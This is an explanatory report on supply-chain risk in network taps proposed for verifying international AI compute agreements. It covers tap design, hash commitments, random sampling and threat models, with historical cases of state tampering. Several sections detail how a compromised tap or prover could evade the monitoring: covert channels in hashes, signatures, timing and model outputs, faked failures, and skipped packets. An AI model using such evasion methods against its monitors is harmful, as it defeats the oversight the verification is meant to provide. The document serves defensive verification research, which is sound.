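# Supply-chain risk in network hardware for verifying AI compute, and whether it can be managed against state actors

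## What do the network devices do, and who has to trust them?

A network tap copies or intercepts the traffic on a data link so that somebody can record it. Stock exchanges use taps to keep complete, precisely timed records of trading, and telecoms companies use them for lawful interception. Researchers who work on international AI agreements have proposed installing taps in the data centres that train and run AI systems, so that one state can check whether another keeps to an agreement. Supply-chain risk here means the chance that somebody who designs, makes, ships, installs or repairs such a tap alters it so that it leaks the data centre's secrets or produces false evidence.

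States might want such checks because they cannot easily trust each other to show restraint in AI. A government that limits its own AI development while a rival continues in secret may fall behind economically and militarily. Asked in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President J. D. Vance answered that he did not know, since China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes the remark as a sign of how contested one-sided restraint is. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares the position to the prisoner's dilemma, and notes that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. Computing power is a natural thing to check because frontier AI needs thousands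 of specialised chips. Electricity has too many other uses, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find.

This literature borrows two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that runs the monitored data centre and must show that it keeps the rules. The verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims, such as a rival state or an international body. Harack and colleagues note that under some agreements a state would be the prover at home and the verifier abroad. Such a state has equal reason to want taps that nobody can fool and taps that do not leak information.

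Network taps are one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. The others are security features built into AI chips, analogue sensors that measure things like power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Taps can help to show whether a known data centre did undeclared work, but they cannot find an undeclared data centre, so they need to be combined with other measures, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards. Baker and colleagues expected the chip-based and device-based layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research and development had been done. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think that a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable. One scheme they outline combines narrow-purpose hardware inside data centres with a separate data centre that both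 sides have verified and that runs confidential checks.

The most detailed tap design is the "Secure Gateway Device" of Cankaya and colleagues, which by April 2026 existed only as a specification and a software simulation running at about 39 megabits per second. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* surveys where taps could be placed and which existing parts would work. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the whole system around the taps. Because Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Baker and the Harack reports, and Baker contributed to Cankaya's survey, their agreement that taps look feasible is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests.

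### From a customer's question to a verdict

When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, the question reaches the data centre encrypted, and a gateway decrypts it. It then travels towards the AI chips as packets, small bundles of data that each have a header containing addresses and a payload containing the content. The packets cross a link with a tap, and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap handles all traffic on the link as one stream, without separating the customer's question from file transfers, administrators' sessions or other customers' traffic.

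The tap computes a hash over each fixed-size group of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, here 256 bits long, and different data will practically never produce the same one. Suppose the two sides have agreed on 150 packets per hash, and one customer's answer fills 120 packets and the next customer's fills 70. One hash then covers all 120 packets of the first answer and the first 30 of the second, and the next hash covers the remaining 40.

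Only the hashes go to the verifier, over a separate fibre. Each hash is a commitment. Once the verifier has it, the prover cannot swap in different data, because the new data would not produce the same hash. The prover keeps the data and an index of which hashes belong to which requests. In Cankaya's survey, the tap stamps each hash with the time and signs it. Cankaya's later system overview removes the time stamp, because its last digits could carry a hidden message, and lets both parties note when the hash arrives.

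Weeks or years afterwards, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The data goes into a closed facility whose only outside connections are a few controlled links. In the version Cankaya recommends, this facility stands inside the prover's own data centre and holds three small computing clusters, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each cluster hashes the data again and compares the result with the commitment. It then re-runs the declared computation to check whether the declared model gives the same answer to the same question, and screens the content against the rules of the agreement. The clusters compare verdicts, and if they agree, a very short result goes to both sides.

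Three things can stop the process early. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the prover has failed outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about the computation, or something may have broken. If the clusters disagree with each other, nothing leaves the facility and an investigation begins.

Random samples suffice because cheating on any scale leaves many false records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false record is

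1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give the verifier a 96% chance of catching a prover who misreports one record in a thousand, regardless of how much traffic the data centre carries. But the formula assumes that every false record fails its check, and it covers only traffic that the tap hashed. If a corrupted tap skips packets, the verifier cannot sample them, however many checks it runs.

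### What a tap contains, and whose hands it passes through

The designs vary, but most of them need the same half-dozen parts.

| Part | What it does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Passive optical splitter | Divides the light in a fibre so that two receivers get the same signal | Slight: it has no electronics, and either side can examine the fused glass under a microscope |
| Transceiver | Turns light into electrical bits and back | Contains a signal processor, a sophisticated chip in its own right |
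| FPGA (field-programmable gate array) | Reads packet headers and computes hashes | A general-purpose chip whose circuit the owner loads after manufacture, so both the chip and the loaded circuit need checking |
| Signing key | A secret number used to sign hashes, showing that they came from this tap | Anyone who copies it can sign forgeries |
| Power supply | Feeds the electronics | Cankaya lists secure power as an open question |
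| Enclosure | Makes it evident if somebody has opened the device | Seals help, but Cankaya does not rely on them alone |

Before an FPGA in a network tap can hash anything, a signal processor in the transceiver has to decide which bits the incoming light represents. Descriptions of taps tend to focus on the hashing, which is simple, so the transceiver is easy to overlook. Cankaya writes that hardening the supply of such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when only one country's security agencies have to trust the result.

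Each electronic part goes through many steps before it hashes its first packet. Engineers design the chip, often with circuit blocks bought from other firms. A factory fabricates it, and a packaging plant mounts the silicon in its case. An assembler solders the chip to a board with memory and other components, and carriers ship the device across one or more borders. Someone configures the device, which for an FPGA means loading the circuit that does the work, and adds the signing key. Technicians install the device on the link, and others later repair or replace it.

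An attacker can intervene at any of these points. Cankaya and colleagues mention malicious third-party blocks at the design stage, changes to the chemical doping of the silicon during fabrication, and the substitution of one piece of silicon for another during packaging. None of these can be fixed in software once the device is in service. Cankaya also describes an "impostor tap", slipped in among genuine ones before installation, and suggests monitoring the taps and their transport from end to end. Repair deserves more attention than it gets. When a tap on the only link to a group of machines breaks down, the operator earns nothing from those machines until a replacement arrives, and so will want spares quickly. Every spare has gone through the same supply chain as the original.

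The proposals mostly start after all this has gone well. The system overview traces a request through an installation that is already live and working, and it leaves secure setup out of scope, although Cankaya says that a full design must also secure each step of the life cycle.

### Where the taps sit

Engineers call traffic between a data centre and the outside world north-south traffic. It includes questions, answers and administrators' commands. East-west traffic runs between machines inside the data centre, and consists largely of the numbers that AI chips exchange while working together on one computation, plus the traffic to and from storage.

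North-south traffic is much smaller in volume than traffic between AI chips. For a unit of 256 AI chips answering users' questions at full capacity, Cankaya estimates north-south traffic of just under 0.8 gigabits per second. The links that would join such a unit to others for a large training run could carry about 205,000 gigabits per second. Recording all north-south traffic is realistic. For traffic between AI chips, Cankaya proposes putting splitters on every link and using a selector to send one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording equipment. This would still miss some traffic, because chips within one rack often communicate over copper wire, which optical splitters cannot tap.

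North-south taps are meant to stop the results of a secret computation from getting out, but they do not stop a prover from running the computation. Cankaya and colleagues therefore treat east-west taps as a second line of defence, and assume that guards and sensors keep any other connection from leaving the building.

A tap can also be passive or active. In a passive tap, a splitter diverts a little of the light, leaving the original signal weaker but otherwise unchanged. The recording electronics are on the side branch and cannot change what the data centre receives. An active tap takes the traffic in, processes it and sends it out again, which adds delay but makes it possible to remove messages hidden in the packets. For example, an outside user who chooses between port numbers 5000 and 5001 when opening a connection passes one secret bit each time, or roughly 10 megabytes a day at a thousand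 connections a second. An active warden is an active tap that overwrites such free choices and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries no message either. Because of the delay, designers favour active taps for north-south links and passive ones inside. The drawback of an active tap on the north-south links is that all of the prover's communication with its own machines runs through the device.

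### Why neither side accepts the other's device

The verifier relies on hashes from a tap inside the prover's building, so it wants to build the tap or buy it from suppliers it trusts. But the tap also handles the prover's confidential data in readable form, and Baker and colleagues warn that without strong precautions such devices could come with hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. If the prover builds the tap instead, the verifier has no assurance that it hashes everything it should. A device has unilateral trust if only one party trusts it and mutual trust if both do.

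The proposals differ in the kind of trust they aim for. Baker and colleagues lean towards mutual trust, based on simple, open designs that both sides have vetted, oversight of manufacturing and assembly, physical scans, and the dismantling of randomly chosen units. They concede that this would be challenging. Cankaya would largely give up on mutual trust for chips, and treats any chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the relying party fabricated and assembled it at home. The gateway design therefore lets each side use its own processors and observe what the other side's processors send out. Cankaya and colleagues conclude that this avoids a whole class of supply-chain problems. It removes the need for a chip that both rivals trust, but each side still needs processors that it can trust itself. Read literally, the requirement to fabricate chips at home also excludes off-the-shelf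 FPGAs for any state that does not make its own.

The rules are this strict because they are meant to hold against state attackers. Cankaya assumes that the prover and the verifier can both carry out OC5 operations. OC5 is the highest class on a scale of attackers drawn up by RAND, an American research organisation, and covers the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Hardly any device would be safe from such an attacker if it did not mind being exposed.

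The designers therefore assume a covert adversary, one that will cheat only if the chance of being caught is low enough. Cankaya takes this model from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an adversary is deterred when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the expected gain from cheating. For instance, a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough if the loss would be more than ten times the expected gain. The verifier can then combine imperfect checks until cheating is not worth the risk, and does not have to make every attack impossible.

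How far this helps depends on what happens after an alarm. An attacker can rehearse in private on a replica of the system and use only the methods that worked. When a hash fails to match, the verifier can't tell from the mismatch alone whether the cause was sabotage or a stray bit flip. If a state can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, being detected has few consequences for it. But the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice, but does not yet specify one.

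## What could a compromised device do for each side?

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit board. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann et al., January 2023) says such a change can leak information, stop a system from working or make it less reliable. As of that date, it says, nobody had reported one in the wild. States have tampered with network equipment by other means, however. A malicious verifier would mostly want a tap that leaks information. A malicious prover needs one that appears to work normally while it produces a false record. A third state that dislikes the agreement might settle for a tap that keeps malfunctioning.

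Any of these attackers has to meet five conditions. The change must get into the device and survive inspection. Something must trigger it at the right time, and its result must be able to leave the device. The attack must stay hidden every time it runs.

*Ten years of hardware Trojans*, a survey written from the attacker's point of view, distinguishes seven routes of attack: the chip's own design team, suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks, chip-design software, fabrication, testing, distribution, and methods specific to FPGAs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that altering chips one at a time does not scale even for very capable states, and that the more serious danger is a backdoor added during design, packaging or fabrication, which spreads through a whole production run. The difficulty of altering chips individually is reassuring for AI chips, which a data centre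 uses by the thousand, but less so for taps. Cankaya estimates that about 150 mid-range FPGAs could handle the north-south traffic of a 200,000-GPU data centre, even if that traffic were a hundred times heavier than expected, and a state might well manage to alter that many chips individually.

Inspection may not find the change. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed countermeasures from design through manufacturing and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

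An attacker needs a Trojan to stay hidden, and the cumulative risk of exposure grows with each use. If each use carries an independent 1% risk, a hundred uses carry a 63% risk. But if a particular check cannot detect a flaw, inspectors will not find the flaw by repeating that check.

| | Malicious verifier | Malicious prover | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Steal model weights, data or code; alter or sabotage the prover's work | Get undeclared results out with no record, or with a false one | Spy on both sides; wreck the agreement with false alarms |
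| Inserting the change | Fairly easy if the verifier supplies the tap | Needs a way into the verifier's supply chain, or access to the tap after delivery | Needs a foothold at a factory, parts supplier or carrier |
| Surviving inspection | Must pass the prover's scans and teardowns | Must pass the verifier's vetting and later spot checks | Must pass both |
| Triggering it | A pattern hidden in a customer's question | A mark on the prover's own traffic | A date or a counter would do |
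| Sending the result | Hash link, stray emissions or a recruited guard; sabotage needs no way out | The normal outbound link | Spying needs a separate way out; for false alarms, bad hashes are enough |
| Staying hidden | The prover must never catch a false hash or an altered packet | Every sampled record must pass, and no other tap may disagree | The fault may show, but not who caused it |

### A verifier that wants secrets

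This problem arose in arms control long before it did in AI. Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a scheme to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo would have contained a sealed unit with sensors and, according to ScienceBlogs (2018), a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. The unit's answers had to carry digital signatures that the Americans could not forge.

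Simmons, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that the signatures could also carry a message that nobody could detect. At first the method could hide only a couple of bits. Two bits would narrow 1,000 silos down to 250, and ten would identify a single one. According to ScienceBlogs, the US National Security Agency agreed that the method worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice, and the scheme was abandoned because of its cost. The background is not entirely certain, since a reader of the blog doubted that the treaty in question limited Minuteman missiles at all, but the weakness in the signatures does not depend on which missile it was. Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, writes that the problem forced a careful study of how one country's equipment might smuggle forbidden information past the other's monitors.

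A verifier's tap in a prover's data centre is in much the same position as the Soviet module. It handles confidential data and regularly sends out short strings of bits that look random. Suppose that a tap sits on a fully loaded link of 100 gigabits per second and sends one 256-bit hash for every megabyte of traffic. The link carries 12,500 megabytes a second, so the hash link carries

12,500 × 256 bits = 3.2 megabits per second

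If the device sent stolen data instead of hashes, it could leak 400 kilobytes a second, or about 35 gigabytes a day. Encrypted data looks as random as a hash, so the prover could not detect the theft by inspecting the bits alone. Leaking a one-terabyte model, which Cankaya and colleagues use as a benchmark for theft, would take 29 days at this rate.

This example illustrates an unchecked tap. In the proposals, the prover recomputes the hashes and would notice the substitution. Replacing every hash would also destroy the verifier's own evidence, so a verifier stealing data slowly would replace only a few and avoid sampling those later. Replacing one hash in a hundred would still leak about 350 megabytes a day. A single hash is exactly long enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key.

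The maximum leak depends on how much data each hash covers. With one hash for every ten megabytes, it falls from 35 gigabytes a day to 3.5. Hashing data in larger groups also helps against dictionary attacks, which the verifier can carry out without a compromised tap. If a hash covers only a short, predictable message, the verifier can hash guesses until one matches. Cankaya proposes dividing the traffic so that there are too many combinations to try. With larger groups, however, the verifier has to demand more data for each check.

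Correct hashes do not rule out a leak either. According to Simmons, by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits in each signature. If the tap in the example signed every hash with such a scheme, it could send only correct hashes and still leak about 2.5 megabits per second. Recomputing the hashes would not reveal the leak. A scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message would leave no room for hidden bits.

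Cankaya adds that a compromised tap could encode secrets in the choice, order or timing of the hashes, and therefore wants taps to deliver them in a fixed order and in batches at fixed intervals. The verifier's device could still convey one bit each time it deliberately produces a wrong result, so Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum rate of such faults. At one fault a day, leaking the encryption key would take more than eight months.

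A malicious verifier might also bypass the hash link. In laboratory demonstrations that Cankaya reviews, radio emissions from computer memory carried about 1,000 bits per second over three metres and about 100 over seven. At the higher rate, sending the one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending the encryption key would take a quarter of a second. The verifier could also recruit inspectors or guards. Cankaya suggests that the prover insist on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch each other.

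### A verifier that alters the traffic

An active tap on the north-south link, unlike a passive one, could let the verifier sabotage the prover by changing incoming data. Cankaya asks how the prover can know that such a tap changes only the timing of the traffic and not its content. A verifier that changed the content could poison a training run, planting a flaw or a backdoor in the resulting model, or it could damage the cluster. Neither attack requires sending anything back to the verifier, so limits on outgoing data do not prevent either one.

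A tap that simply stopped working would be expensive too: Cankaya puts the revenue of one busy 256-chip unit at about $100,000 a day.

Baker and colleagues suggest making sabotage harder by keeping monitoring devices off the internet, so that the verifier cannot easily send a message to many of them at once. This protects a tap on the north-south link less well, because customers' questions pass through it. A verifier could pose as a customer and put the trigger in an ordinary question. A compromised active tap could also add stolen data to the answer that customer receives. Cankaya proposes countering a tap that edits traffic by giving the prover its own passive taps before and after the active one, so that the prover can compare what went in with what came out.

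### A prover that wants a false record

If none of the taps is compromised, a cheating prover must hide its instructions in the incoming traffic, bring any undeclared model past the taps on the storage network, run the work without leaving traces in the other internal taps, and get the results out past the north-south taps. Controlling a north-south tap would let the prover send instructions in and results out without having to hide them.

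Cankaya's survey gives a rough idea of how much data the results would involve. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs at full capacity might produce 100 million tokens a second, a token being a word or part of a word. To remove 0.1% of that output, the prover has to move 100,000 tokens a second. At 16 to 32 bits per token, this takes

100,000 × 16 to 32 bits = 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second

For 0.01% of the output, the requirement falls to 160–320 kilobits per second. This estimate is illustrative, and Cankaya calls its assumptions somewhat arbitrary. Its upper end matches the capacity of the hash link in the earlier example only by coincidence. The prover's results would leave over the normal outbound link.

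How much a compromised tap would help depends on how much data the prover could already smuggle past an honest one. Cankaya's informed guess is that strict rules on outgoing traffic could hold hidden messages to about 100 bits per second. The 0.1% would need at least 16,000 times more. Cankaya calls the uncertainty around this figure the most important unknown in judging whether north-south taps are enough on their own. Cankaya and colleagues estimate elsewhere that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a model's normal answers, because re-running a computation does not yet reproduce them exactly. That comes to 10 megabits per second for the cluster above, several times what the prover needs. Until re-running becomes more exact, a prover may have little reason to risk tampering with a tap.

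The estimate also fits some kinds of cheating better than others. A tenth of a percent of the output is only what 100 of the 100,000 GPUs produce, so a prover that wants to sell or use secret answers in bulk gains little from it. But a long secret computation can have a very short result. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a prover could send about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures and choosing the point at which each answer breaks off. That is far too little to steal a model but plenty to report which of several secret experiments worked.

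A prover that does compromise the tap cannot just switch it off, because the verifier expects a steady supply of hashes and would notice if they stopped. The prover may get away with blaming a malfunction once or twice, but a tap that fails whenever the prover has something to hide will attract an investigation. The compromised tap therefore has to keep sending hashes. For each false one, the prover must hold matching data that will also pass the later re-run. The tap cannot hash data that does not exist yet, so the prover has to use computing power to prepare this data in advance. If a third party has its own monitoring hardware on the same link, the prover must make that hardware produce the same false account at the same time.

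Leaving out selected packets is easier than inventing a whole record. The prover marks certain packets, and the compromised tap lets them through without including them in any hash. Every hash the verifier receives is then genuine, and the prover can produce the data behind it. Normal traffic varies, so slightly fewer hashes than usual would not stand out. To detect the omission, the verifier needs an independent measure of how much traffic crossed the link.

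A verifier that supplies the tap has little trouble putting a Trojan in it, but struggles to get secrets out while the prover is watching. The prover controls both the traffic that could trigger a Trojan and the link that would carry results out, but it has to tamper with a device that came from its rival's supply chain. Its best opportunities may come after delivery, when the tap is in its building.

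### A third state

Cankaya's threat model has two attackers, the prover and the verifier, and assumes that each colludes with the companies in its own country. A third state with neither role may have a factory or supplier whose parts end up in both sides' taps, so a single backdoor added there could reach both.

Spying would be harder for a third state than for the verifier, because a third state doesn't receive the hashes. It would have to intercept the hash link between the two parties, or use an active tap to put stolen data into responses sent to customer accounts it controls.

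False alarms are much easier to produce, because one wrong bit is enough to make a hash fail. If a Trojan spoils one hash in a thousand at random, a verifier that checks 3,200 of them has a 96% chance of finding at least one that fails. An honest prover is then as likely to fail the check as one that misreports one record in a thousand. A prover that recomputes every hash immediately can object before the verifier challenges anything. But the fault then lies in the verifier's tap, and the prover has reason to suspect an attempt at espionage.

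The risk of detection deters a covert adversary but has little effect on a third state. A prover or verifier loses if its tampering is discovered, whereas a third state wants the parties to find the fault and only has to hide its own role. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of escalation based on ambiguous technical signs, and wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. A saboteur who obtained the test results could design a Trojan whose faults looked like typical false alarms.

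## What have states done to network and monitoring equipment before?

States have tampered with communications equipment at most stages between its design and its repair. The evidence is uneven, because the CIA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) described some operations in internal documents, while other cases rest on what unnamed officials told reporters.

| Stage | Case | Who did it | Hidden for | How it came out |
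|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Crypto AG's cipher machines | CIA and West German intelligence | About 50 years, though not free of suspicion | Journalists obtained a secret CIA history |
| Vendor and factory | Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies | Israel's Mossad | Seven months for the pagers, up to ten years for the walkie-talkies | Israel set them off |
| Technical standard | The Dual EC random-number generator | NSA, as leaked documents strongly suggest | A year until researchers saw the flaw, seven until the leak | Research, then leaked documents |
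| Software | Juniper's firewalls | Hackers linked to China, according to unnamed sources | Three years | Juniper reviewed its own code |
| Transit | Routers and servers | NSA | Nearly four years at least | Leaked documents |
| Installation and upkeep | UN camera relays in Iraq | US intelligence, according to unnamed officials | Three years | Officials talked to a newspaper |

### Owning the company that sells the device

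Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, rigged the machines so that they could read the messages. According to the German broadcaster DW, more than 120 countries bought them. Customers included Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican, and SecureWorld quotes the Washington Post as saying that sales continued well into the 21st century. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) provided proof in February 2020, after the Post and the German broadcaster ZDF had obtained a classified CIA history that described the agencies' secret ownership of the company. *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020) notes that the documents were new, but that people had long known the company was weakening its machines for the Americans.

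One customer, Syria, briefly had machines without the weaknesses. Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto AG, travelled to Damascus several times to deal with Syrian complaints, and apparently fixed the machines without asking headquarters. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic traffic, and the chief executive, who knew about the CIA's involvement, fired Frutiger. The firing also angered the CIA, which would rather have kept him quiet on the payroll, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, a reprint from the Post. An engineer who knew the design could find the flaw, but most customers had nobody like that. Buying from a neutral country didn't help them either, which matters for any plan to have a neutral supplier build network taps.

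Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, created its own vendors to supply Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group backed by Iran. Two former agents described the operation in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Mossad sold Hezbollah more than 16,000 walkie-talkies with explosives in their batteries, using shell companies to hide that it was the seller. In 2022 it began work on pagers, which it made itself and sold under the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese firm, licensed through another shell company. It also hired the saleswoman Hezbollah was used to dealing with. The agents said she did not know she was working for Mossad.

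Hezbollah put the pagers it had bought through airport security scanners in February 2024 and found nothing suspicious, according to Dawn's *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024), a Reuters report. In each pager, six grams of plastic explosive lay between two battery cells, next to a detonator that had no metal parts and did not show up on X-rays. The battery model did not exist on the market, so Israeli agents had set up online shops and web pages for it in case a buyer looked it up.

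The battery's low capacity was a clue, however. The explosive and its wrapping filled about a third of the pack, so it held far less charge than a 35-gram battery should. Hezbollah noticed that the batteries drained too fast, but it was still handing out pagers hours before they exploded on 17 September 2024. By Reuters' count, that attack and the one on the walkie-talkies the next day killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in November that he had approved the pager operation, according to L'Orient Today's *Ex-Mossad agents detail how they built and sold explosive pagers to Hezbollah*.

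Hezbollah scanned for the wrong thing and missed the bomb in the battery. Comparing the battery's weight with its measured capacity would probably have shown that something was wrong. The battery was the device's power supply, and the power supply is the part of a network tap that designers have so far thought about least.

The timing of the pager attack is just as relevant. Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised* reports that Israel discovered on 11 September that some of the devices had gone to Iran for inspection. US officials told Axios' *Israel conducted Lebanon pager attack fearing Hezbollah was onto the operation* (2024) that Israel then had to choose between using the pagers and losing them. The covert-adversary model assumes that an attacker holds back as detection becomes more likely, but an attacker whose devices are already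 in place and can do damage may instead strike before an inspection. Among network taps, this applies mainly to active ones.

### Weakening a standard, then changing one number

Devices make their encryption keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA designed a random-number generator called Dual EC, which the US standards institute NIST recommended in 2006. It uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*. It takes its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*. Now suppose that somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Then

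*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

and a single output gives away the next secret number, and with it all later output. Whoever picks *Q* can arrange to know *d*, and nobody else can tell.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this weakness in 2007. In 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had planted it, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the NSA declined to address the allegation.

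Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, had added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008. Bloomberg, citing three employees and a former intelligence official, reported that Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor but that the Pentagon had made the algorithm a condition of certain contracts. Juniper later said that, as precautions, it had chosen its own *Q* and fed Dual EC's output into a second generator, which would have hidden the raw output from an attacker.

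Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the code from dozens of software releases and found that the second generator never ran. Two routines shared one loop counter. The first set it to its final value, so the loop that should have called the second generator stopped before it started. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing the bug, and several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in that routine also overlooked it at first. The raw output was sent in messages that anyone on the line could read, and it contained 30 of the 32 bytes an attacker needed. A computer can try the remaining 65,536 possibilities very quickly.

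In 2012 somebody exploited this by replacing Juniper's *Q* with a different one. The intruder changed little besides one coordinate of the point and the expected answer in the generator's self-test. Bloomberg reports that the hackers did it on the server where Juniper prepared new versions, so customers received the altered software as an official release. The new output looked as random as the old, and Checkoway and colleagues conclude that no test of it could have exposed the change. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015 by reviewing its source code. The company had noticed break-ins in 2012 and 2014, but took them for attempts to steal trade secrets.

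The attackers' identity is less certain than their actions. Bloomberg names APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. Juniper blamed only an unnamed state hacking unit. According to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*, the US government had still not said publicly who was responsible five years after the disclosure, and the NSA could not find the "lessons learned" report it had told a senator's office it had written.

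If the attribution is right, one state took over another state's backdoor by changing a single number. A verifier who hid a backdoor in a tap would run the same risk. Like Juniper's firmware, a tap that signs its hashes needs random numbers, at least to create its signing key. Engineers also prepare the circuit for a tap's FPGA on ordinary computers, much as Juniper prepared its firmware, so an attacker could tamper with it at the same stage. Russian hackers used a similar route against SolarWinds, a Texan software company, and the backdoor they put in its updates helped them get into nine US agencies and at least 100 companies.

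### Adding hardware at the factory

The best-known allegation of factory tampering, apart from Mossad's batteries, is unproven. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had secretly added tiny chips to the motherboards of Supermicro, an American server maker, at subcontractors' factories in China. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine cited 17 unnamed people.

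Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the allegation in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple and Amazon, and an investigations firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a broader version in 2021, but it has never shown the public an altered board. Many people should have been able to photograph and test such a board, so its absence counts heavily against the story. The allegation therefore cannot serve as evidence of what states have done. Whether they could do it is a separate question, and researchers have built working hardware Trojans in the laboratory.

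### Opening the box on its way to the customer

The NSA has tampered with genuine equipment after honest manufacturers shipped it. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article from the NSA's internal newsletter, describes how staff intercept a shipment of servers or routers, divert it to a secret location, install a "beacon" that will later contact the agency, repack the devices and send them on. The article describes such operations as among the most productive of the NSA's hacking unit. Another internal document, quoted in The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014), defines supply-chain operations as intercepting a target's equipment to modify it.

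The newsletter article became public in May 2014, and Der Spiegel published a fuller version the following January. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a passage about devices bound for Syria's state telecoms company. One beacon sent no signal for several months before it called back. The NSA had expected access to Syria's internet backbone, and found that the country's mobile phone network ran over the same equipment.

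Photographs published with the leak showed NSA staff opening a Cisco box. Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began offering to ship equipment to decoy addresses. But Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* says that the leaked document contained no details of specific Cisco products or implant techniques and disclosed no new vulnerability. Without those details, Cisco had no way to tell customers what to look for.

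A decoy address helps when an agency cannot tell which of many identical routers is going to its target. The destination of taps for a treaty would be harder to hide, because both governments would know which data centres would receive them and roughly how many they needed. The NSA's routine also makes it more plausible that a state could alter a large data centre's taps one by one.

### Spying through the inspectors' own equipment

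The closest precedent for a tap in a rival's data centre is a set of video relays in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had the task of ridding Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. From 1993 it placed cameras, eventually more than 300, at weapons plants and research sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations.

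*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reports that the American technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relay stations and placed some of the stations near important nodes of the Iraqi army's microwave network. The antennas picked up ordinary military traffic between commanders and their troops, which interested US military planners but had little to do with forbidden weapons. The cameras still gave the inspectors a nearly live view of distant sites.

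The system's main designer, a military intelligence engineer, gained access through repeated "maintenance" trips to Iraq between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little about the trips that he clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, a US Air Force colonel whom Washington eventually recalled. Officials in Washington said they had deliberately kept the operation from UNSCOM's successive chairmen, Rolf Ekeus and Richard Butler.

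UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio that coincided with flights of American U-2 spy planes, but could not trace them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad reported to Tehran that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the UN's headquarters in the city. British intelligence intercepted that message and asked the NSA for an explanation in May 1997, but did not get one. None of this became public until Gellman's article of March 1999.

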